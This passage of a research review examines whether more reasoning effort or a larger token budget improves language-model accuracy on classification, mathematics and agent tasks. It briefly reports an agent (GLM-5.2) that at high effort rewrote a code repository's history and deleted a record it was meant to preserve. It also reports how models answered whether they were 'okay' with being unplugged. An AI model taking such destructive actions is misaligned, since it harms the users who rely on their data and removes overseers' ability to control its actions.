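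The test could have missed small gains. On the voting game, a difference of 3.4 points between two prompts was not significant, though 2.9 points was significant on the larger set of promises. An effort level that added a point or two would have gone undetected, and several such gains in a row could add up to a useful improvement. The scores also combine all labels, so a change confined to a few rare ones would barely affect them. Çelebi and Penczynski reached the same conclusions using weighted F1, but such a change would barely affect that measure either.

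Çelebi and Penczynski's introduction describes high effort as less useful than their own results show. It says that for the GPT models, reasoning at high and extra-high effort either brings no benefit or significantly worsens performance compared with no reasoning. Yet GPT 5.4 gained significantly on two of the three tasks when it had only one-line labels, and GPT 5.4-nano gained 6.5 points on promises even with the full codebook text. GPT 5.4's only significant loss at high effort in the table above was 11.5 points, on the voting game without definitions. With the codebook text in the prompt, reasoning had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, with or without examples.

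### Definitions that reasoning cannot supply

The loss on the voting game makes sense because the model had only a one-line prompt to rate the player's level of strategic thinking from 0 to 3. In game theory, a level-0 player does not consider what the others will do, a level-1 player responds to opponents assumed to be at level 0, a level-2 player responds to opponents assumed to be at level 1, and so on. What counts as level 0 differs from game to game, and the prompt did not include the codebook's definition.

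Suppose a player writes, "The others will follow their own information, so I should too." A model could label this level 1, because the player takes one step of reasoning about the others, or level 2, if it counts following one's own information as already strategic. A model that reasons at length is likely to choose one numbering scheme and apply it carefully. If that scheme starts one level too high, the model will get nearly every message wrong by one level, and do so more consistently than a model answering from a general impression. This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it would account for a drop of 11.5 points on a task where the model could clearly read the messages.

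The notation from the first section makes the limit precise. Write c for the convention that the annotators followed. The model draws its working z from p(z | x), where x is everything in the prompt. If c is neither in the prompt nor in what the model learned in training, then

p(z | x, c) = p(z | x).

Reasoning can only bring out information that is already in the prompt or the training. The model would generate the same reasoning, with the same probabilities, whichever convention the annotators had used, so the reasoning contains no information about the convention, whether it runs to 100 tokens or 10,000.

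Reasoning can help even without a definition when the concept is familiar. GPT 5.4 gained 9.5 points this way when classifying promises. It gained 19.7 points on the coordination games, perhaps because players often wrote out their chain of thought, so the model could count the steps. Its score on those games was still 11.6 points below the result with the codebook text.

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning can't make up for missing codebook content, but their results on the promise task fit that conclusion less well. There, GPT 5.4 did better with one-line labels and reasoning (82.7%) than with the codebook text, either with reasoning (73.0%) or without it (74.2%). The text of the rules seems to have led the model away from the annotators' labels. Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the one-line prompt raised accuracy to 89.8% without reasoning. Annotators often apply a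 rule a little more loosely or strictly than its wording suggests, and examples show a model how they applied it.

The weaker models gained more from reasoning. With the codebook text in the prompt, reasoning added 6.5 points on the promises task for GPT 5.4-nano, 8.4 for the large Qwen model and 9.4 for the small one. On the voting game, it also raised the small Qwen model's score by 10.5 points, from 70.8% to about 81%. But without reasoning, worked examples raised that score to 82.8%, and once they were in the prompt, reasoning no longer improved it.

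These codebooks are unusually good because formal theory defines the categories. The messages also come from games with fixed rules and a narrow vocabulary. Çelebi and Penczynski describe this as a best case and expect results in other fields, where definitions are shorter and text is more varied, to be closer to those from their one-line prompt. With that prompt, the effect of reasoning ranged from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 19.7, so researchers with less detailed codebooks need to measure the effect for each task. The headline result of 82–88% agreement with human annotators is also for GPT 5.4 only, not all four models. Given the same material, the small Qwen model agreed with the annotators on only 68.2% of the coordination messages.

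### Choosing among dictionary meanings

A second classification study covers more models and has many more possible labels. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which of a word's dictionary meanings applies in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,861 word uses, with meanings from WordNet, a large lexical database. The list of labels changes with each word. For "fields" in a sentence about an English village church, the model had to choose from 17 meanings, including enclosed farmland, open plain and battlefield.

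The main prompt included the sentence, the five sentences before it and the one after. It also defined every candidate, often with synonyms and examples, so models always had the label definitions, as they did with the full codebook text. The table shows each model's best accuracy, in per cent, at each effort level.

| Effort | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Nano |
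|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95.0 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 89.9 | 77.0 |
| Medium | 95.2 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 83.6 |
| High | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Extra-high | 95.6 | not offered | 94.6 | not offered | 91.8 | not offered | not offered |

Raising effort from the lowest to the highest level changed accuracy by less than a point for six of the seven models. GPT-5.5's gain of 0.6 points is about 30 of the 4,861 word uses, and Grok 4.3's loss of 0.2 points is about 10. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's best score is ±0.6 points. Comparing two effort levels on the same word uses would detect smaller differences than that interval suggests, but the smallest differences in the table are probably noise.

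GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, is the exception. It gained 7.3 points, or about 355 more correct answers, with 6.6 of those points coming between low and medium effort and only 0.7 between medium and high. It therefore also reached a plateau, but needed more reasoning than the other models to do so.

Even at the lowest level in the table, all seven models were already doing some reasoning. Philippov and colleagues tested the step from no reasoning to some reasoning on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With the full prompt, turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 92.4% to 93.4%. With a minimal prompt, which gave only the sentence and brief definitions, it raised accuracy from 91.2% to 92.5%. The full prompt without reasoning was about as accurate as the minimal prompt with reasoning, and cost a fifth as much ($35 per million word uses, against $176).

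Richer prompts also helped the strongest models more than higher effort did. At high effort, the full prompt beat the minimal one by 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 1.0 for GPT-5.5. With the full prompt, raising effort from lowest to highest added 0.9 and 0.6 points, respectively. The codebook study found the same pattern with different texts and labels.

### A step and then a plateau

Results from outside classification show a similar pattern and help explain it. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) gave models about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten sets, covering subjects including mathematics, physics, medicine and industrial sensor data. This is not a test of classification, because many of the questions need calculation or specialist knowledge and the options are usually specific to the question, but the model still picks one option from a list, as a classifier does.

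Preet and colleagues capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens on the low setting, 8,192 on medium and 24,576 on high, with another 4,096 tokens allowed for the answer. They also checked the logs for reasoning in the "no reasoning" setting. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned in that setting. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens when it did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore allow a clean comparison between reasoning and direct answers.

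GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of accuracy rising sharply and then levelling off. It answered 61.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning, 73.4% under the low cap and 73.9% under the medium cap. About 95% of the total gain came with the first thousand tokens of the budget. The other three models gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points when the cap rose from low to medium.

GPT-5.4 had gained nothing from reasoning in the codebook study once it had full instructions, so its 12-point gain here depends on the questions as well as the model. A physics problem contains the information the model needs to work out the answer, but answering directly leaves no room for that work. The model has much less to work out when it is classifying a two-line message and the prompt lists and defines the labels.

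Similarly, prompts that ask for reasoning stop helping when a model already reasons by itself. Preet and colleagues tried five such prompts, including plain chain-of-thought, on eight model configurations for which they had not otherwise requested reasoning. Each prompt raised average accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over a direct answer, and the differences among the five were not significant. On four configurations that already reasoned by themselves, none of the prompts changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

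Performance often levels off as the budget rises, but it sometimes falls. It fell with increasing effort on the German employment clauses in the previous section, and some studies report declines at very large budgets. Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did slightly worse on word meanings, but the declines were too small to count as evidence that more reasoning hurts.

### Caps that models do not reach

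The plateau occurs partly because models leave most of a large cap unused. At the medium cap of 8,192 tokens in *ReasonLab*, average use ranged from 590 tokens (7%) for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 (20%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These averages also limit how much a larger cap could possibly help. Let B be the cap, M the average number of tokens spent per question, and s the share of questions on which the model reaches the cap. Those questions use at least B tokens each, so they contribute at least s × B to the average. Their contribution cannot exceed the average itself, which gives

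s ≤ M / B.

The share of questions on which the model reached the cap, s, is at most 590 / 8,192, or 7%, for GPT-5.4 and at most 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On all other questions the model stopped by itself, so a higher cap would not change what it wrote, apart from ordinary run-to-run variation. Even if a higher cap corrected every answer it affected, GPT-5.4 could gain no more than 7 points. The real limit is much lower, because s would reach 7% only if the model used the entire cap on those questions and no tokens on the rest.

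When classifying the irony tweets in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged about 390 tokens per tweet under a cap of 2,048. At that average, it can have reached the cap on at most 19% of the tweets (390 / 2,048), and it probably did so on very few.

The limit assumes that the model reasons the same way whatever the token cap, but the model may write more tersely from the start if the prompt states the cap. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested such a prompt on Qwen3-14B, and effort levels on two of OpenAI's open-weight models, using 698 science and general-knowledge questions. Because shorter reasoning may only mean that the model stopped sooner, they compared runs of the same question at matched lengths. Two runs that end at 300 and 900 tokens with the same answer may have been identical for the first 300. The shorter run would then be no more efficient, because it only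 left out 600 tokens that didn't change the answer.

In *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically spent only 600 to 850 reasoning tokens on a search task, even with a large budget available. The model received a transcript of a day in the US Congress, about 2,800 sentences long, and had to return the exact start and end times of a quotation. This task isn't classification either, and the model can check its answer against the transcript.

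Those tokens helped much more when the prompt was badly arranged. With the timestamps before each sentence and the question after the whole transcript, reasoning raised exact matches from about 37% to between 72% and 77%. Putting each sentence before its timestamps and the question at the top raised exact matches to about 89% without reasoning and 95–96% with it. As with the codebooks, improving the prompt helped more than adding reasoning to a poor one.

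McCammon's token counts also suggest that models adjust the length of their reasoning to the task. With the question placed first, median use across the tested models grew by about 100 tokens for each additional sentence in the quotation. Median use also rose by about 25% when the wording of the quotation differed slightly from the transcript. OpenAI describes this behaviour as intended, and according to its *Reasoning models*, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Classifying a short message with clearly defined labels is a simple task by most standards, so raising the effort setting may lengthen the reasoning only slightly.

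### Tokens spent without effect

Unused token caps explain only part of the plateau, because models sometimes use the extra tokens and still give the same answers. When classifying word meanings, GPT-5.5 cost $5,040 per million items at low effort and $10,700 at extra-high effort. The prompt was the same, so nearly all of the extra cost must have come from reasoning, which must have more than doubled. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so each additional correct label cost about 94 cents.

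Wrong labels in the answer key account for much of the remaining error. Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against three successive versions of the key. Accuracy was 85.4% on the original, 91.8% on a 2022 revision and 95.6% on their own correction, for which three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 suspect items. The last correction alone raised the score by 3.8 points, over six times as much as raising the reasoning effort from low to extra-high did. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5, because the researchers used its disagreements with the older key to choose the items for review. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the items were chosen, gained 3.3 points from the same correction.

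Some distinctions are also too fine for anyone to draw reliably. WordNet has one meaning of "however" for a concession and another for a contrast, and a sentence about two medical studies can fit either. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the reviewed items (Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 98.7% without any change in its answers. Most of its remaining errors were therefore confusions between closely related meanings, which longer reasoning is unlikely to resolve.

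### Models that kept improving

Unlike models that level off after the first step, Claude Sonnet 4 improved only at the second step in *ReasonLab*. It scored 68.1% both without reasoning and under the low cap, where it spent 406 tokens per question, then rose to 70.2% at the medium cap. Preet and colleagues report this same 2.1-point gain both as the benefit of enabling reasoning and as the benefit of raising the cap from low to medium. Their conclusion that enabling reasoning matters far more than enlarging the budget therefore rests on GPT-5.4, the only other model whose reasoning they could fully turn off.

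One possible reason is that 1,024 tokens were too few for the harder questions. An average of 406 could come from many easy questions that took 200 tokens and a minority that reached the cap, and the later gain may have come from that minority. The questions also included competition mathematics, where a half-finished solution is often useless. Classification rarely needs such long reasoning, but it might when a label depends on a long document or dozens of written conditions.

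Among the classification results, Claude Opus 4.8 is the most likely case of a gain that appears only at higher effort. Its accuracy on word meanings did not improve between low and medium effort (93.7% and 93.6%), then rose to 94.2% at high and 94.6% at extra-high. The rise from medium to extra-high is one point, or about 49 more word uses classified correctly. Philippov and colleagues report only the best run at each level, so part of the rise may be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also dipped at medium before rising at high.

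Stopping at the lowest reasoning setting can mislead a developer, and testing a third, higher setting reveals the mistake. A developer who compared Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning and under the low cap would have seen no difference and might have concluded that reasoning didn't help with those questions. One who tested GPT-5 Nano only at low effort would have rejected a model that gained 6.6 points at the next level.

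## Can a very large budget make a model worse?

Accuracy can fall when a model reasons for long enough, but the clearest declines come from tasks designed to cause them and from models that researchers forced to keep reasoning. Most of those tasks involve mathematics, puzzles or agent work. They are relevant to classification mainly because they suggest why long reasoning goes wrong, and some of those explanations fit classification better than others.

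### Tasks built to cause a decline

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers performance, which they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Their simplest task is counting. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the two sentences, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, which were statements about probabilities and other numbers in one version and snippets of Python code in the other. Each version has 2,500 questions.

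Another task tests whether models rely on misleading features. The model predicts a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10, using facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours predict the real grades well, with a correlation of 0.73, while several other facts have little or no connection to them. The answer is a number rather than a label, but the model must still decide which facts matter, as a classifier must. The researchers also used 200 logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid by combining clues. They estimated that the largest grid, eight by eight, takes about 6,400 tokens to solve without backtracking, well within the budgets they allowed.

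Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning mainly in two ways. They ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. They gave other models a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told them they had to use all of it, but the actual length of reasoning rose only modestly with the requested budget.

In the other, the prompt named no budget. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest answers to all the questions with the second shortest, and so on. Every question appears at every rank, so longer answers cannot look worse just because they come from harder questions. An answer may still be long because the model had already gone wrong, in which case the length is a result of the error, not its cause.

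The researchers called a trend inverse only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points or the typical error in the predicted grades rose by more than 0.05. The table lists the models that declined.

| Task | Told to use the whole budget | No budget named |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | All three Claude models | All three Claude models, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 |
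| Counting, Python distractors | All three Claude models | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| Grades, no examples given | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | None clearly (the paper gives conflicting accounts of DeepSeek R1) | All nine models |

Some of the declines were large. Claude Opus 4 counted almost perfectly without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with numerical distractors and to about 80% with Python distractors. With five numerical distractors and no reasoning budget specified, DeepSeek R1 scored about 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest.

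Gema and colleagues found no similar effect on ordinary tests. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, and accuracy barely changed with the length of reasoning, even on GSM-IC, which contains irrelevant facts. They also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and results mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning. The study therefore shows that long reasoning can hurt, but tasks designed to produce that effect cannot show how common it is.

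### Where accuracy turns down in mathematics

Small models also get worse at ordinary mathematics if researchers force them to keep reasoning. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) inserted "Wait" whenever one of three small versions of DeepSeek R1 would have stopped. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. All three models showed the same rise and fall on three sets of problems.

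Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for the turning point in finer steps. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The budgets ran from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, and the software forced the models to reason for exactly that long. The benefit of each step is its marginal utility,

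MU(t) = Acc(t + Δt) − Acc(t),

where Acc(t) is accuracy at budget t and Δt is 500 tokens. A negative value means that the extra tokens lowered accuracy.

The researchers also counted answer flips between budgets and report that right-to-wrong flips start to outnumber wrong-to-right ones at about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both models and the published flip counts for R1-32B.

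| Forced length | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy | Wrong to right (R1-32B) | Right to wrong (R1-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 87 | 52 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 67 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 11 | 83 |

The flip counts cannot be right as described. Only flips between right and wrong change the number of correct answers, so for N problems

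MU(t) = (wrong-to-right flips − right-to-wrong flips) / N.

Accuracy rose by two points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but it would have fallen if right-to-wrong flips outnumbered wrong-to-right flips from 7,000 on. According to the caption, each row counts all flips from that budget up to 16,000. If so, the counts should shrink down the table, but the right-to-wrong column grows. The row for 2,000 would also mean a net gain of 80 correct answers on a test with 60 problems.

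Zhou and colleagues also report an accuracy of 55.8%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 60 can produce. They say they ran the models at temperature 0, which should give one fixed answer per problem, but they may have averaged several runs. The turning point of 7,000 tokens is therefore unreliable. Both models' reported accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens, and R1-32B's then fell by 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

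In the same study, the best number of tokens was lower for easier problems. On MATH-500, a set of problems graded by difficulty, R1-32B did best at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 7,500 on the hardest. Labelling a short message usually takes less reasoning than even an easy mathematics problem, so accuracy might start to decline even earlier. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions.

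When R1-32B chose its own reasoning length, without forcing, it was right on 54.2% of the problems where it used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% of those where it used 12,000 to 16,000. But these are different problems, and models reason longer on hard ones, so the drop is weak evidence that the extra tokens reduced accuracy.

### Choosing a function from a list

Of the experiments that report a decline, the one in *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) is the closest to choosing a label. It tested how AI agents call outside software. The agent picks a function from a list and then fills in its arguments, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. Each task had two to four functions. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with no special training in long reasoning. Qi let it reason up to a token cap, then cut it off and asked for the answer.

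On 100 tasks, accuracy was 41% with a direct answer, 68% with 8 reasoning tokens and 69% with 16. It then fell to 63% at 32 tokens and 59% at 64. The main experiment used 200 tasks and larger token caps. Qi sorted its errors by type, which separates errors in choosing a function, a classification task, from errors in filling in the arguments, which is not classification. All figures for the main experiment are percentages of the 200 tasks.

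| Token cap | Function and arguments right | Function right | Wrong function from the list | Function not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 30.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 96.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 46.0 | 32.5 | 20.0 |

Overall accuracy fell by six points between 32 and 64 tokens, but the model chose the right function slightly more often. The early decline therefore came entirely from errors in the function's arguments. The drop from 69% to 59% in the smaller experiment may have the same cause, so it is weak evidence that 16 tokens is the best budget for choosing a label.

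With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model picked the right function less often than with no reasoning. But 256 tokens is a small budget for a reasoning model, fewer than GPT-5.2 averaged per tweet when classifying irony.

Another of Qi's experiments suggests that the model could still identify the right function after long reasoning. Once the model had reasoned, the software picked the name on the list to which the model gave the highest probability. This way, the model never chose a wrong function at 256 tokens, and overall accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.0%. The result suggests that the collapse occurs when the model writes its answer freely after a long text, whereas Qi attributes it to reasoning that leads the model to the wrong function. A classifier that can output only the permitted labels might avoid much of this loss.

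The collapse also depends on whether a model can stop before reaching the cap. The Qwen model always ran to the cap, however large. The 7-billion-parameter version did too, and its score fell from 82.5% at 32 tokens to 14.0% at 512. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini stopped early on about two thirds of the tasks at the larger caps. Its score fell from 86.0% to 57.5% over the same range but stayed well above the 29.5% it scored when answering directly. Qi expects that models trained to reason may do best with much more than 32 tokens.

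### Newer models at their highest settings

Results from models released in 2026 are less worrying. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight of these models at several effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high.

That difference is too small to show that the higher level was worse. At the higher level, the model lost eight tasks and gained five, with one run per task at each level. If effort made no difference and each changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues say such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. The largest drop at the top of the effort scale was Kimi K3's, from 72 tasks at high effort to 65 at max, also in single runs.

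They also analysed published results for 113 software tasks, with four attempts per task at each effort level. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at extra-high. It solved seven only at extra-high and twelve only at high, a split that chance could easily produce too.

Agents can also fail in ways that a classifier cannot, because more effort means more actions as well as more reasoning. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At its highest effort, it did more checking but also rewrote a code repository's history, removing a record it had to preserve.

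Multiple-choice questions are closer to classification. Sun and colleagues tested all eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts at each question. At least seven of the eight models scored highest at their top tested effort level. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 78.8% at low effort to 90.0% at extra-high, and GPT-5.6-sol from 91.0% to 93.1%. Each call allowed up to 128,000 output tokens, but the models may have used far fewer.

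Zhou and colleagues had found a decline on the same questions. R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions. The newer models are much stronger and stopped reasoning on their own, whereas the software forced R1-32B to reason to each length. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but a fixed list of answers does not by itself make long reasoning harmful.

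In the codebook and word-meaning studies, where higher effort mostly left accuracy unchanged, the models' reasoning was far shorter than 16,000 tokens. Most classifiers would reach that length only if forced to.

### Distraction by irrelevant detail

Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the counting task and found a recurring pattern in which it covered the distractors, then the simple answer, then the distractors again. The models seemed to be attempting to use everything in the prompt, which is often a good approach.

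The distractors caused trouble mainly when they looked relevant to a counting problem. When the researchers inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead, accuracy fell by at most about two points. OpenAI's models handled the numerical distractors well but had trouble with questions worded like famous problems. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a well-known probability puzzle, and then asked only for the number of rooms. o3 often tried to solve the puzzle instead. It did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because they made the question look less like the puzzle.

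Irrelevant details could plausibly distract a model during classification, because most of them are about the same subject as the rest of the text. For example, minor complaints in positive film reviews distracted Huang and Wang's models. A long email or medical record contains many more such details than a tweet, so the risk is probably greater.

### Second-guessing a correct answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 cases in which R1-32B had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it had counted too many and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, its reasoning became repetitive and unfocused.

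Those cases show how a model can lose a correct answer, but they were chosen because they ended badly. Reconsidering also corrects wrong answers, so its net effect on accuracy depends on whether it corrects more answers than it loses.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, provide a way to estimate that balance. They cut a model's reasoning at every line break and made it answer from what it had written so far. They counted the questions that it answered correctly at some point but got wrong at the end. Most of the tests used models that answer questions about images. The rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for questions with open answers. So a short list of options seems to reduce the problem without removing it, although the two groups contain different questions.

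Some of those correct early answers were probably lucky. A model that switches at random among four options will eventually land on the right one, and this method counts it as having known the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should make the rate higher for multiple choice, but it was lower. That is evidence against luck as the main explanation, though luck could still have contributed.

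In their tests on VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, models had a correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on 4% to 10% of questions, depending on the model. These losses barely show in overall accuracy, which full reasoning changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points compared with a direct answer. Reasoning had therefore corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, or slightly more.

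In text classification, a model that reconsiders its answers is most likely to change them on ambiguous items, which no calculation can settle. It may therefore change many answers with little effect on accuracy.

### Drift towards misleading features

The grade predictions give the most direct evidence that long reasoning can change which details a model relies on. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours, the best predictor of the real grades. As the reasoning budget grew, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Sleep was a poor predictor in these data, although it is easy to argue convincingly that poor sleep harms a student's work.

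The decline disappeared for every model except o3-mini when the prompt included 8 or 16 example students and their real grades. The examples let a model compare a new student with similar ones instead of relying on a theory about what affects grades.

This explanation fits classification best. The error it describes resembles the losses on the voting game and the German employment clauses, where models probably applied a plausible standard that differed from the annotators'. Those losses came at ordinary effort levels, so this kind of error doesn't require a very large budget, though such a budget might make it more consistent.

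Longer reasoning can also change which of two answers a model chooses when the question has no correct answer. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they felt "okay" or "not okay" about being unplugged. As reasoning grew longer, the share of "okay" answers fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Answers to most of their other questions about AI safety showed no clear trend.

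### A wider spread of answers

Ghosal and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. They suggest that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, which helps at first and then hurts. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line. The model's typical answer is a distance d from the best one, its answers have variance s², and the reward for an answer follows a bell curve with variance w². The average reward is then

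1/√(2π(w² + s²)) · exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²))).

The reward peaks at s² = d² − w², where its derivative is zero. If the model's typical answer is far from the target (d > w), some extra spread helps because more answers land near the target by chance. Once s² exceeds d² − w², more spread lowers the reward because too many answers land away from the target. If d is no greater than w, the typical answer is already close enough that any extra spread lowers the reward.

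Labels do not lie along a line, but a similar calculation works for them. Suppose a classifier has accuracy A on K equally common labels, and longer reasoning replaces a share ε of its answers with random guesses. Its new accuracy is

A + ε(1/K − A).

Replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses lowers its accuracy whenever it was better than chance. With two labels and an accuracy of 95%, replacing a tenth of the answers lowers accuracy to 90.5%. Extra spread could therefore explain why a good classifier gets worse, but not why it improved earlier.

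The direct evidence for this explanation is narrow. Ghosal and colleagues measured the spread of answers in only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. The spread increased as they inserted more "Wait"s, but that does not show that it caused the errors. Qi's models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers involved no random sampling, yet they still collapsed.

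Running a classifier many times on the same item could distinguish the two explanations that matter most for labels. If a large budget only makes its answers more variable, the most common label should still be right. If the model has shifted to relying on a misleading feature, most runs will agree on the wrong label.

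## When is a measured decline produced by the test itself?

Measured accuracy can fall as the reasoning budget grows even when the model's reasoning has not got worse. This can happen because unfinished answers count as wrong, answers vary by chance from run to run, researchers make models continue past the point where the models would have stopped, and hard questions take longer than easy ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice exams, but all of these problems can also occur in classification tests.

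### Unfinished answers count as wrong

If a model reaches its token limit, say 4,096 tokens, before it finishes, most tests record the missing answer as wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats it as a separate outcome, using a method from medical statistics for studies in which a patient may die of one disease, die of another, or still be alive at the end.

One of their examples is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it got a remainder wrong and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the token limit.

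R(B), W(B) and U(B) are the shares of attempts that are right, wrong and unfinished at budget B, and they add up to 1. The usual accuracy score is R(B), while accuracy among finished answers is R(B) / (R(B) + W(B)). The table gives these figures, in per cent, for three of the ten models that Jiang and colleagues ran. Each model made 13,870 attempts at competition mathematics, working step by step with its separate thinking mode off.

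| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.3 | 11.7 | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 97.6 |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen3-14B fails mostly by giving wrong answers and Qwen3.5-9B by running out of tokens. A higher token limit could reduce only the second kind of failure. Leaving out the unfinished attempts would be misleading, because they were probably on the harder questions. Qwen3.5-9B would then look as good as Gemma 4 31B, although its share of right answers across all attempts was nine points lower.

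Truncation alone cannot make accuracy fall as the cap rises. If the cap doesn't affect the text before it, as Jiang and colleagues assume, a larger cap only lets more attempts finish, so R(B) cannot fall. *Budget Internalization* (2026) builds its curves this way from saved runs and counts only correct responses that finish within the budget, so the curves cannot show a decline. Truncation creates a false decline when the reasoning gets longer but the limit stays the same, for example when a researcher turns reasoning on or raises the effort level.

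### One limit for reasoning and answer

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 arithmetic word problems with reasoning on or off, under the same limit on total output. At 512 tokens, the model scored 93.1% without reasoning and 56.9% with it. Only 37.4% of the reasoning runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The rest scored 31.8%, which accounts for the total:

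0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 ≈ 56.9.

The 31.8% accuracy with reasoning is inflated because, when the software found no answer, it took the last number in the unfinished text. Without this fallback, accuracy would have been below 6%. At 2,048 tokens, the gap had closed.

Nie and colleagues also ran five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. These tasks are closer to classification because each answer comes from a short list. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

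| Output limit | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.9 | 16.6 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
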